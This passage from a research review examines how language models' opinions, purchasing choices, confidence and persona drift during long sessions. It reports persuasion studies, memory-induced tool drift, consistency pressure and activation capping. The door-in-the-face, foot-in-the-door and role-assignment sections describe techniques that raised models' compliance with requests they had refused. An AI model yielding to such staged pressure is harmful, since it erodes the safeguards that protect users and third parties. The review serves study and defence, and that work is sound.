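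Their results on technique still make it doubtful that good reasons caused most of the shifts. If they had, citing facts should have changed GPT-5's stated positions much more often than citing the support of admired people, but the rates were 72.7% and 64.4%. The gap was wider for Claude Sonnet 4, at 27.2% and 15.1%. For actions, the choice of technique made no detectable difference. The comparison is imperfect, because a model told to cite admired people can also include an argument, and a model told to cite facts can make them up.

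Shifts caused by reading are harder to defend in this way. Books as famous as these were almost certainly in the models' training data, at least through quotation and commentary. The questions included a TikTok ban and insurance for fertility treatment, and most of the books contain no evidence about either. Reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* changed 51% of Grok 4's answers. There is little reason for a model already trained on the conservative case to change half of its answers because it has just read that case again.

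### The masking test

Geng and colleagues used the masking test mentioned earlier to find out whether particular passages or the general slant of the text moved the models. They ranked every sentence in a work by how closely its meaning matched each political question. In one version of the test, they blanked out the 10, 50, 100 or 200 closest sentences and gave the model the rest. In the other, they gave the model only those closest sentences. Each result is based on three works and ten questions, or 30 answers.

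Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers to these questions after reading the full conservative works, and still changed 90% when the 200 closest sentences were blanked out. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, but this was only a change from five answers to two. For both models, blanking out more sentences sometimes raised the rate.

These results fit the idea that slant matters more than particular passages, but they can't confirm it. An 80,000-word book has about 4,000 sentences if they average 20 words, so masking 200 leaves 95% of the book. The ranking can also miss relevant sentences. For example, a sentence about meddling officials bears on a ban on single-use plastics but doesn't mention plastic, so it probably wouldn't be masked.

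The reverse experiment is more informative. Geng and colleagues report that the selected sentences alone did not change answers as much as the whole book did. But when Grok 4 was given sentences from the conservative works, ten changed 76.7% of its answers, and 200 changed 90%, as many as the whole book. Removing the selected sentences from the book, however, made no difference. Both results make sense if the slant is present throughout the book and the model needs only a little of it, but they would also make sense if relevant arguments were present throughout. To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs text that has a slant but no bearing on the question.

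### Unrelated text and later choices

Jeong and colleagues tried something close to this. After an argument about, say, online privacy, their agent went on to research an unrelated topic on the web. It spent 56% longer on the task than an agent that had read neutral text in the same position, and visited 16% more sites. But a third group, which had read no added text at all, behaved much more like the persuaded agents than like the neutral ones:

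| Before the task | Seconds spent | Sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 83 | 2.5 |
| Neutral text | 61 | 2.1 |
| Persuasive text | 96 | 2.4 |

The group that read the neutral text was the unusual one, and agents that had resisted the argument behaved much like those that had accepted it. So earlier text affected later work, but the results don't show that a change of opinion was the cause.

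Studies of shopping choices give better evidence about purchasing agents. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Some questions included a cue suggesting a treat, such as having just earned a small reward, and others included a practical cue, such as replacing something worn out. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a treat cue.

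Such a cue concerns the purchase itself, so a model can fairly use it. Another experiment by Sun and colleagues is closer to drift. Before a neutral question, they placed eight shopping questions about different products, without answers, so the model had no choices to copy. Seven open-weight models chose the premium version 49% of the time when all eight questions carried practical cues, and 74% when all eight carried treat cues. This 25-point difference is larger than the effect of doubling the premium version's price, which lowered its share by 15 points on average in a related test. Because the two histories were of equal length, the result doesn't need a retest baseline.

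A shopping assistant's shift may be reasonable when the cues come from the user. Somebody who has bought eight treats may well want a ninth, and Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring what the user likes. Cues from a seller don't justify the shift, because a supplier who fills forty messages with talk of quality and well-earned upgrades has revealed nothing about what the buyer's employer wants.

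It is harder to say what changes inside the choice. Sun and colleagues start from a standard value function,

$$u = \alpha_Q\, q - \alpha_P\, p$$

where $q$ is quality, $p$ is price, and the two weights determine how much extra a buyer will pay for better quality. One theory of human choice predicts that a treat cue makes buyers more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. The models bought the premium version more often, but usually not because they had adopted a new exchange rate between price and quality. As in the moral cases described earlier, the cues had most effect where a model was nearly undecided without them.

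Reasoning before answering did not reliably reduce the effect of the cues. In the four Qwen 3 models, the effect stayed as large or grew. By contrast, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that in one-shot choices between gambles, reasoning models were less affected by wording and order and came closer to maximising the expected payoff. The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement, since a model can calculate the expected value of a gamble but not whether the better jam is worth another two dollars.

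Numbers in the context can shift a valuation too. *Anchoring* is the pull of an arbitrary figure on a later estimate. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) examined six open-source models and found that their output probabilities mostly moved towards the anchor, though the size of the shift varied a lot between models. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) studies the same effect in simulated price negotiations. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong and gave way when they were right but unsure, so confidence seems to protect a model against anchoring more than accuracy does.

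Earlier outcomes can also change the scale on which a model judges new ones. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), two models rated gains and losses from trading stocks, and the researchers fitted curves in which the rating grows with the amount raised to a power $\rho$. When a model rated each outcome alone, $\rho$ was between 0.26 and 0.43. With the model's own previous ratings in context, $\rho$ rose to between 0.52 and 0.68, and with the outcomes side by side it was almost 1. Doubling a gain raises its rating by 27% at $\rho = 0.35$ and by 52% at $\rho = 0.6$. Gains also counted for more than losses, but only when the model rated each outcome alone. A one-shot measurement of how much an agent cares about an extra $1,000 may not apply once the agent has a few earlier deals in its context.

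### Memories from earlier sessions

Many assistants save notes about their user and add them to the context of later sessions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether notes about a user's private habits affect professional work. They wrote 105 scenarios in seven fields, including finance, law and healthcare, in which the agent has to call a software tool and choose its settings. In one, the agent is about to merge a large product catalogue for a user who skims novels. The right setting for checking the data is "comprehensive", but the note about skimming might lead the agent to pick "quick".

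The researchers ran every scenario five times with no memories, five times with neutral memories and five times with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. For both the neutral and the trait memories, they measured the share of critical settings that came out worse than with no memories. Drift is the share with trait memories minus the share with neutral ones. The neutral memories provide the kind of baseline that Geng and colleagues lacked.

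| Model | Neutral memories (%) | Trait memories (%) | Drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5 | 79.7 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.9 | 72.3 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.0 | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8.1 | 66.0 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 50.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.2 | 38.3 | 33.1 |

These results are worst cases. Dabas and colleagues had a language model revise each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and kept the most effective version. The numbers therefore don't measure how often such drift occurs with real users.

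The revisions also allowed the memories to reuse words from the tool's settings, which could have produced much of the effect. To check, the researchers gave each scenario the memories from another scenario about the same trait, with no shared vocabulary. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. Unlike the masking test, this is good evidence that slanted text can prime a model even when the text is irrelevant to the task.

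An experiment on Llama 3.3 70B suggests that a trait memory, such as a note that somebody clips coupons, works partly like an instruction to buy cheaply. Dabas and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity when they openly instructed it to, for example, save time or money in every decision. They found that trait memories pushed the activity in the same direction. When they pushed it back the other way, 49 of 66 altered settings returned to their correct values.

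Software that manages memories can make this worse by dropping the circumstances. For example, it may store "eats quickly because meals bore him" as a general preference for speed. A small number of memories can be enough. In the scenarios about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 88% when a quarter of the memories showed the trait and 89% when all of them did. GPT-5.4's rate rose more gradually.

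Neither of the two defences tested fully solves the problem. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% for neutral memories. A separate model that screened the memories beforehand removed every harmful one from these scenarios, where private life and work never overlap. But on 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it discarded 39% of the relevant ones and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

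## Pressure to stay consistent with earlier answers

Over a long session, an agent's context fills up with its own replies. *Consistency pressure* is the tendency of these earlier answers to shape later ones. It can hold a valuation steady. For example, a purchasing agent that refused an offer of $120 at message 3 may refuse it again at message 40 partly because the first refusal is still in its context. Consistency pressure can also cause drift if the facts change and the agent keeps refusing an offer that a fresh copy with the same facts would accept.

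### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model continues a pattern in the text. Training has taught it to predict what comes next, and after ten answers of "no" the eleventh is likely to be "no" too. Another possibility is that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence. If a competent source has already picked B, B is more likely to be right. The most humanlike explanation is commitment. People tend to defend a position they have taken because it is theirs, and a model trained on human writing may do the same.

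| Explanation | If the earlier answer is removed | If the same answer is attributed to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Textual pattern | The effect disappears | The effect remains, since the words are the same |
| Evidence | The effect disappears | The effect depends on how reliable the other source is |
| Commitment | The effect disappears | The effect disappears |

Removing the earlier answer shows how strong the pressure is, but it can't separate the three explanations, because they all predict the same result. Attributing that answer to someone else is more informative, though not decisive. A model that is good at predicting dialogue will predict that speakers agree with themselves more than with strangers, so a subtler version of the pattern explanation makes the same predictions as the commitment explanation.

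How much weight does an earlier answer deserve? By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{answer } B)}{P(A \mid \text{answer } B)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{answer } B \mid B \text{ is right})}{P(\text{answer } B \mid A \text{ is right})}$$

With two options, an independent source that is right 75% of the time makes the last fraction 3, which should raise a probability of 50% to 75%. The fraction is usually 1 for the model's own earlier answer, because the model sampled that answer from the same knowledge it has now. The exception is an answer based on work the model can no longer see. If an agent refused $120 after comparing a dozen quotes, and compaction then deleted the quotes, the refusal is good evidence about what they contained.

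### Hiding the answer or changing its author

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. They either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

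Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones under blank advice. Across all kinds of advice, the reasoning model o1-preview changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones. The condition with a hidden answer and blank advice is a retest baseline, so seeing the first answer made these models change their answers less often than they would by chance alone. Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 points, although it contained no new information.

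To check whether the model was just copying the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, against 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was clearly still using the question. It still kept about a quarter of the planted answers, a large share for such an easy question. Another test used fictitious cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. A visible answer had much the same effect there, which rules out the explanation that text in the context was simply outweighing knowledge from training.

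The researchers then told the model that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect vanished, with the model changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. This counts against the simple pattern explanation, because the answer was still there. It also counts against the evidence explanation, since an answer from a similar model should count as some evidence. However, the prompt described that other model's accuracy as unknown, which gave some reason to ignore its answer.

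Who gives an answer also affects how confident a model is in it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions and presented each of the four options as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's, so three in four of these answers were wrong. Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 points when the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities and 27 when the model chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Confidence also matched accuracy better when the answer came from the user, so undue suspicion of users does not fully explain the gap.

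The larger gap for stated confidence fits a later result. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) concludes that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to it. An agent's statement that it is sure of its price is therefore not very good evidence that the price is right.

This does not mean that models generally resist changing their answers. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. For example, if Gemma was 80% confident in B and an adviser with 70% accuracy chose A, its confidence in B should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37% and change the answer. Unless its initial confidence was above about 77%, Gemma usually switched even when the adviser's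 accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance on a two-option question.

Models switched answers less often under opposing advice when they could see their first answer, but the size of the effect varied widely. Gemma's switching rate fell from 85.0% to 39.2%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 87.9% to 83.8%. Some of that switching was warranted, because the adviser was sometimes described as highly accurate. Still, an earlier refusal in the transcript may do little to keep a model like GPT-4o refusing once somebody contradicts it.

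### The Putin essays

The best-known claim that models behave as if committed to their earlier answers comes from a psychology paper, *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him on four questions, telling it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Its ratings still moved strongly toward the essay's position.

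The researchers acknowledged that a model that continues the tone of its context would do the same, so they ran a second study with 900 conversations. In some, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In others, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful. People's attitudes change more when they seem to have a choice, which psychologists explain by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having acted against one's own views.

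Being given a choice strengthened the change in GPT-4o as well. The average ratings after positive and negative essays were 1.76 standard deviations apart when the model was ordered to write the essay and 2.32 apart when it had a choice. Better essays didn't explain the difference. The effect of choice was no smaller after Lehr and colleagues adjusted for the essays' quality and tone, as rated by Claude 3.5.

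In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times, with either the model or the user writing the essay. Ratings followed the essay's slant in every version. This suggests that the essay worked much like the political books in Geng and colleagues' experiments, and that commitment isn't needed to explain the shift in ratings.

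But they did not vary whether the model was offered a choice, which was the stronger part of the original argument. A shift in every condition also doesn't show that the shifts were equally large, so authorship could still add to the effect. Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), say that new data overturn the criticism. They also say they never claimed the model was sentient, only that it mimics human dissonance.

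Neither side tested a simpler explanation for the effect of choice. In human writing, people who choose to praise a politician usually like him, while people ordered to praise him may not. A model that has learned this pattern would rate the politician higher after a "free" choice to praise him, even without any pressure to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

The difference in materials may explain why the essay result seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a visible answer lost its effect when it came from another model. An essay has a slant and arguments that can influence a reader regardless of who wrote it, whereas a one-letter answer has little to influence a reader except its source. A negotiating agent's own messages fall in between, since they often give a position and the reasons for it.

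### Runs of answers and single words

The clearest evidence for pattern continuation comes from cases where the earlier answers are about different items. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, nine in ten of which went the same way. A verdict on one meal is almost no evidence of whether the next is healthy, and it doesn't commit the model to anything.

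Verdicts nevertheless moved towards the majority by about five percentage points on average, and roughly twice as much on items where the model had been unsure. Five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty, and their position in the conversation made no difference. Runs of "no" had a stronger effect than runs of "yes". The average effect is small, and it would almost disappear if the roughly 7% of replies that could not be classified had all gone against the trend.

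An agent that has just turned down several offers may thus be slightly more likely to turn down the next one, especially if that offer is near its reservation price. This is another reason to put each valuation question to a fresh copy. Where that isn't practical, Temkit recommends mixing items with expected answers of "yes" and "no".

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked inside 22 open-weight models to see how an earlier answer has its effect. Each conversation had two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. The first answer was planted, and the two versions of the conversation differed only in that one word. The measure is the *coupling*,

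$$\kappa(q_1, q_2) = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No})$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of answering "yes" to the second question, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive $\kappa$ means that the first answer pulls the second in the same direction.

In each model, a single pattern of internal activity accounted for most of the link between earlier and later answers. Erasing it left at most 15% of the effect in the instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions and hold conversations), while erasing a random pattern left at least 75%. Because the same pattern was involved for chess, foods and animals, the effect probably doesn't come mainly from reasoning about each subject.

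The direction of the effect was much less stable. Armstrong strengthened the "yes" pattern by a fixed amount and counted how often the second answer moved towards "no". This happened for at most 21% of questions in three models without instruction tuning, for 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions, and for 96% in one later release of a small Qwen model. So two models can represent the same earlier answer similarly but shift their next answer in opposite directions.

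### Refusing a large request first

A seller sometimes opens with a request so large that the customer refuses, then asks for the smaller thing they wanted. Psychologists call this the *door-in-the-face* technique. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews found a reliable but small effect.

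Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested door-in-the-face requests on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of 60 small requests asked which of a class of real institutions best fitted some allegation, in the model's opinion. The matching large request asked the model to rank every institution in the class, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. The models declined the large request in 82% to 100% of trials.

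Each small request was sent ten times under each of four conditions: on its own (the direct request), after the matching large request (the retreat), after a neutral factual question about the same institutions, and after a large request on a different topic. A reply counted as compliant only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was. The last column below gives the approximate change in log-odds from the direct request to the retreat, calculated from the average rates.

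| Model | Asked directly (%) | After factual question (%) | After matching large request (%) | Change (points) | Change (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 | +1.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 | +1.9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 | +0.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
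| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 | −0.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 | −2.9 |

The technique worked on four Anthropic models and backfired on three others, one of them also from Anthropic. The small changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 moved about as far as Opus 5 in log-odds. Its gain in percentage points looks modest mainly because it almost never complied when asked directly.

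Jordan kept only requests that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. These requests were close calls for Opus 5, and close calls tend to produce larger shifts. This selection can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted in the opposite direction, because Gemini complied almost as often as Opus 5 when asked directly.

The harmless factual question lowered compliance on all nine models, by between 3.7 and 34.5 points, so a completed exchange does not by itself make a model more obliging. A study that used this condition as its only baseline would have reported a 13.5-point gain from the technique on Haiku 4.5, where the technique actually does worse than asking directly. The reason for the drop is unclear. A model that has just given a neutral factual answer may continue in the same neutral manner, which would be another case of pattern continuation, but nobody has tested this.

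The large request on a different topic tests whether any refusal would have raised compliance. On Opus 5, it raised compliance by 16.8 points, so a little under half of the 36.5-point gain came from having refused something extreme, and the other 19.7 points came from the retreat from that particular request. On five models, an unrelated refusal significantly lowered compliance, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. (The paper reports the largest drop for Haiku 4.5, which can't be right if Haiku complied only 29.8% of the time to begin with.) All nine models complied more after the matching large request than after the unrelated one, significantly so on seven, so the retreat itself helped, or at least never hurt. The models differed in how they reacted to a refusal in the context.

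The gains did not carry over to other kinds of request. Jordan also tested six models on borderline requests from public benchmarks that each model had sometimes refused. No model complied significantly more often after a retreat, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often. Most of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. When Jordan rewrote 265 of them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 every time without a retreat.

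Jordan's explanation is that a refusal continues to apply to whatever it covered. If a model refuses to declare an objective ranking because that would claim too much certainty, it can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself. But a refusal to write a set of instructions also covers a shorter set. The scope of the earlier refusal therefore determines which later answers are under pressure to stay consistent with it.

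The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Opus 5 ended 90% of its refusals with an offer to do something else, compared with 66% for Haiku 4.5. But these offers did not help predict later compliance once Jordan accounted for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one. A direct test would edit the refusal and keep both requests the same. The main results also come from a single family of requests in English, and most of the models can change without notice.

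### Agreeing to a small request first

The opposite technique, *foot-in-the-door*, begins with a request that the other party will grant. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) compared seven persuasion techniques in 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models. Getting the model to grant an easier, related request first, which they call commitment, had one of the two largest effects. They warn against reading the results as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on how each prompt worded the technique.

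In Jordan's comparison, this opening raised the share of requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse from 33% to 66%. Making a request that the model refused and then retreating to a lesser one made no clear difference. The two approaches were tested on different kinds of requests, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Calling the technique "commitment" doesn't establish that commitment causes the effect. An earlier "yes" also gives the model a pattern to continue, and it may suggest that such requests are acceptable in the current session. In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the comparison conversation has no first exchange, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would attribute the first answer to another model, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

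### The same opening with different buyers

A supplier who wants $120 could open at $200, wait for the refusal and then come down. This would make $120 easier to get if the purchasing agent reacts to its own refusal as Opus 5 did, but harder if it reacts as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. None of these experiments involved prices, which differ from opinions because all offers above the agent's limit are the same kind of request and differ only in amount.

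If Jordan's explanation is right, what the agent accepts later would depend heavily on how it words its refusal. It could accept $120 without contradicting itself after saying "That is far above the market price," but not after saying "I can't pay more than $100." Developers could test this easily by inserting each reply in a transcript and comparing what the agent accepts next, although the second reply also reveals the agent's limit to the supplier.

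A supplier who doesn't know which model the buyer is using can't tell whether a high opening will help or hurt. The buyer's developer has a similar problem, because a test on one model is a poor guide to another. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 come from the same company and complied equally often when asked directly, but they ended up 52 points apart after the same opening move.

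## Change in the assistant's persona during long sessions

Early in its training, a language model learns to continue text of every kind, so it can write as a pirate, a lawyer or an angry customer. Developers then train it to answer by default as a helpful and honest AI assistant. A model's *persona* is the character or manner in which it answers, and *persona drift* is a change of persona during a session. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that this later training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant persona.

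The purchasing agent might start out writing like a careful employee and end up writing like the supplier's old friend. If it then accepts $120, as a friend might, its valuation has changed, but if it still refuses, only its way of writing has.

### From persona to choice

A persona can change a model's valuations, at least when a prompt assigns it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models choose between pairs of tasks drawn from thousands, and fitted a score to each task from these choices. When a prompt told the model to be evil, its scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with its scores as the ordinary assistant.

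The researchers then looked for these preferences inside the models. They estimated the scores from a model's internal activity $x$ on reading a task:

$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$$

The fitted direction $w$ is called the preference vector. In Gemma 3 27B, adding it to the activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other made the model choose the first task anywhere from 1% to 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the change. The same vector, fitted only to the assistant's choices, also controlled choices under six other personas. So the personas appear to share some of the mechanism for making choices but to use different valuations in it. But these personas came from explicit prompts, which are partly instructions, rather than from drift during a session.

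Assigned personalities also affect bargaining. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents told to be highly agreeable gave up more than 40% of the refund they sought by the final turns, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10% for most of the dialogue. The effect can be hard to see in the conversation itself. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved off their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the usual 95%, but accepted a deal in only 1%, compared with the usual 37%.

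### What changed in real coding sessions

It is much less clear whether a persona that drifts without such a prompt has similar effects. The main evidence is ContextEcho, a benchmark Ding and colleagues published in May 2026 and revised in October. Its 57 real sessions came from 29 donors, are mostly programming work, and contain between 28 and 2,484 user messages each. ContextEcho defines a shift as a drop in the 0–3 score for the assistant's usual manner, compared with replies after filler text.

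In one representative session, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 0.83 points, Claude Opus 4.1 hardly moved, and the small model Command R7B became slightly more formal. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning before answering predicted the size of the shift.

The assistant's persona shifted early in the sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had moved by 0.68 points after one step of the agent's work, and Sonnet 4.6 had moved by the same amount after 25 steps. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. The 169 compactions made little difference, with an average change of −0.03. Replacing the real session with a shuffled or unrelated one changed the gap by less than 0.02.

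The model seems to pick up the manner of a working transcript and continue in it, much as it continues a run of earlier answers, rather than gradually losing its character under pressure. Consistent with this, transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shifted the same model about twice as much as transcripts from OpenAI's Codex. If a supplier's chat works the same way, most of any change in the purchasing agent's manner would come in the first few messages, and shortening or compacting the session would do little to prevent it.

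### How solid the shift is

The 23-model comparison uses a single Claude session. Ding and colleagues then measured Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions and found an average shift of only 0.165 points, about 5% of the scale. Five judge models scored the same replies and disagreed on whether the manner had loosened or tightened, with averages ranging from −0.116 to +0.166. The consensus of two of them was 0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.060, which includes zero.

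The differences between models are more reliable, since every judge found larger shifts in Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. An extension in September 2026 found a shift of 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5, 0.16 in Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 in GPT-6. The five judges' averages for Sonnet 5 spanned 0.28 points, so a disagreement of that size could account for all of Sonnet 5's shift but not Opus 5's.

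Some of the evidence does not depend on a judge. When asked for a single command with no introduction, four older Claude models typically wrote two to eight times as much after the representative session as after filler, so their manner did change. Newer Claude models mostly kept to strict formats.

None of this shows whether the model *values* anything differently, and the scale can't measure that. A reply scores 3 if it denies having preferences and 0 if it states one outright, so a model's score can fall from 3 to 0 without any change in how it ranks its options. Ding and colleagues illustrate the scores with five of Sonnet 4.5's replies about its favourite programming language. The replies' scores range from 3 to 0, but all five name Python first.

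The pattern across questions also suggests that the models were talking more freely. In six models that drifted, answers to questions such as "Are we friends?" shifted by 0.63 points on average, while answers to questions such as "What is your name?" shifted by 0.09. Answers to plain factual questions didn't shift at all in 21 of 22 models.

Models' stated preferences do not reliably predict their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking predicted 94% of seven models' choices between outcomes, but it also found a gap between those preferences and what the models did.

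### Why a 78-token reminder seemed to work

Ding and colleagues also tested a remedy, an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted before the question. It tells the model "You are an AI assistant. You don't have aesthetic preferences" and adds that it has no opinions about the user. It then gives an example of a one-line reply to a request for a command. Scores rose almost to the maximum for nearly all the models tested, and the effect lasted for at least 100 further messages on Claude Sonnet 5.

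The reminder almost guaranteed a high score, because the scale gives high scores to a model that says it has no preferences, and the reminder tells the model to say so. The reminder also raised scores in models that had nothing to recover from. Opus 4.1 averaged 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the real session, but 2.77 with the reminder. It can't have been returning to its original manner, because it had never scored nearly that high.

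In ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the researchers replaced the reminder with placebo exchanges that had the same structure but covered unrelated topics, to measure how much of the effect had nothing to do with persona.

| Text inserted before the question | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Request for short note headings | 1.90 |
| Request for unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Request for numbered lists | 2.16 |
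| The 78-token reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, given twice, without the demonstration | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the reminder's gain. A few terse exchanges of any kind seem to make the model drop the manner it had taken on during the long session. On a separate test of strict output formats, this effect accounted for nearly all of the gain. Sonnet 5 complied 82% of the time with nothing inserted, 89% with the unit conversions and 90% with the reminder.

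Restating the session's original goal word for word did much worse, and its effect on manner faded towards that of inserting nothing. This needn't worry the buyer's developer, who cares more about the price limit than the tone. But it means that a reminder that makes the purchasing agent sound as it did at first is no evidence that the agent is following its original price limit again.

### The Assistant Axis

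Lu and colleagues looked for the persona in the model's internal activity instead of its replies. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. The *Assistant Axis* is the average activity during ordinary answers minus the average while fully playing a role:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The position of a reply is the projection of its activity $h$ on this axis, $\langle h, v \rangle$, and a lower value means the model is further from its default persona.

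The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the assistant's end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations with emotionally distressed users or about whether AI is conscious.

The coding result seems to contradict ContextEcho because the two projects measured different things. Ding and colleagues checked this on Qwen 3 32B by pushing its activity back along the axis. This restored the model's internal position, but its score for manner fell by 0.24. A model can therefore drift on one measure of persona and not on the other.

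The axis does have some connection with what a model will agree to. When a prompt assigned a role suited to a harmful request, the models complied in 65% to 89% of cases, against less than 5% when they got the request alone. Lu and colleagues reduced this with *activation capping*, which stops the position from falling below a floor $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

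If $v$ has length 1 and the floor is 3, capping adds $2v$ to a reply at position 1 and leaves a reply already above the floor unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. This internal change, which is linked to persona, altered what the models did as well as how they talked.

An agent far from its default persona doesn't necessarily concede more. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues took two models that had not yet had assistant training and pushed them towards the assistant persona. The models then described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful, so an agent that moved away from that persona might become harder to bargain with.

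The work also bears on how long a supplier's influence would last. The wording of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of insider information, and a series of practical questions brought it back to the assistant's range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns, after consistently complying with earlier unethical requests. By analogy, a routine question about delivery terms might undo much of the effect of thirty-nine chatty messages. But each user message also depends on the earlier conversation, so these figures don't rule out a lasting effect of the history. Sending the same final message after different histories would test for one.

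### Assigned styles fade

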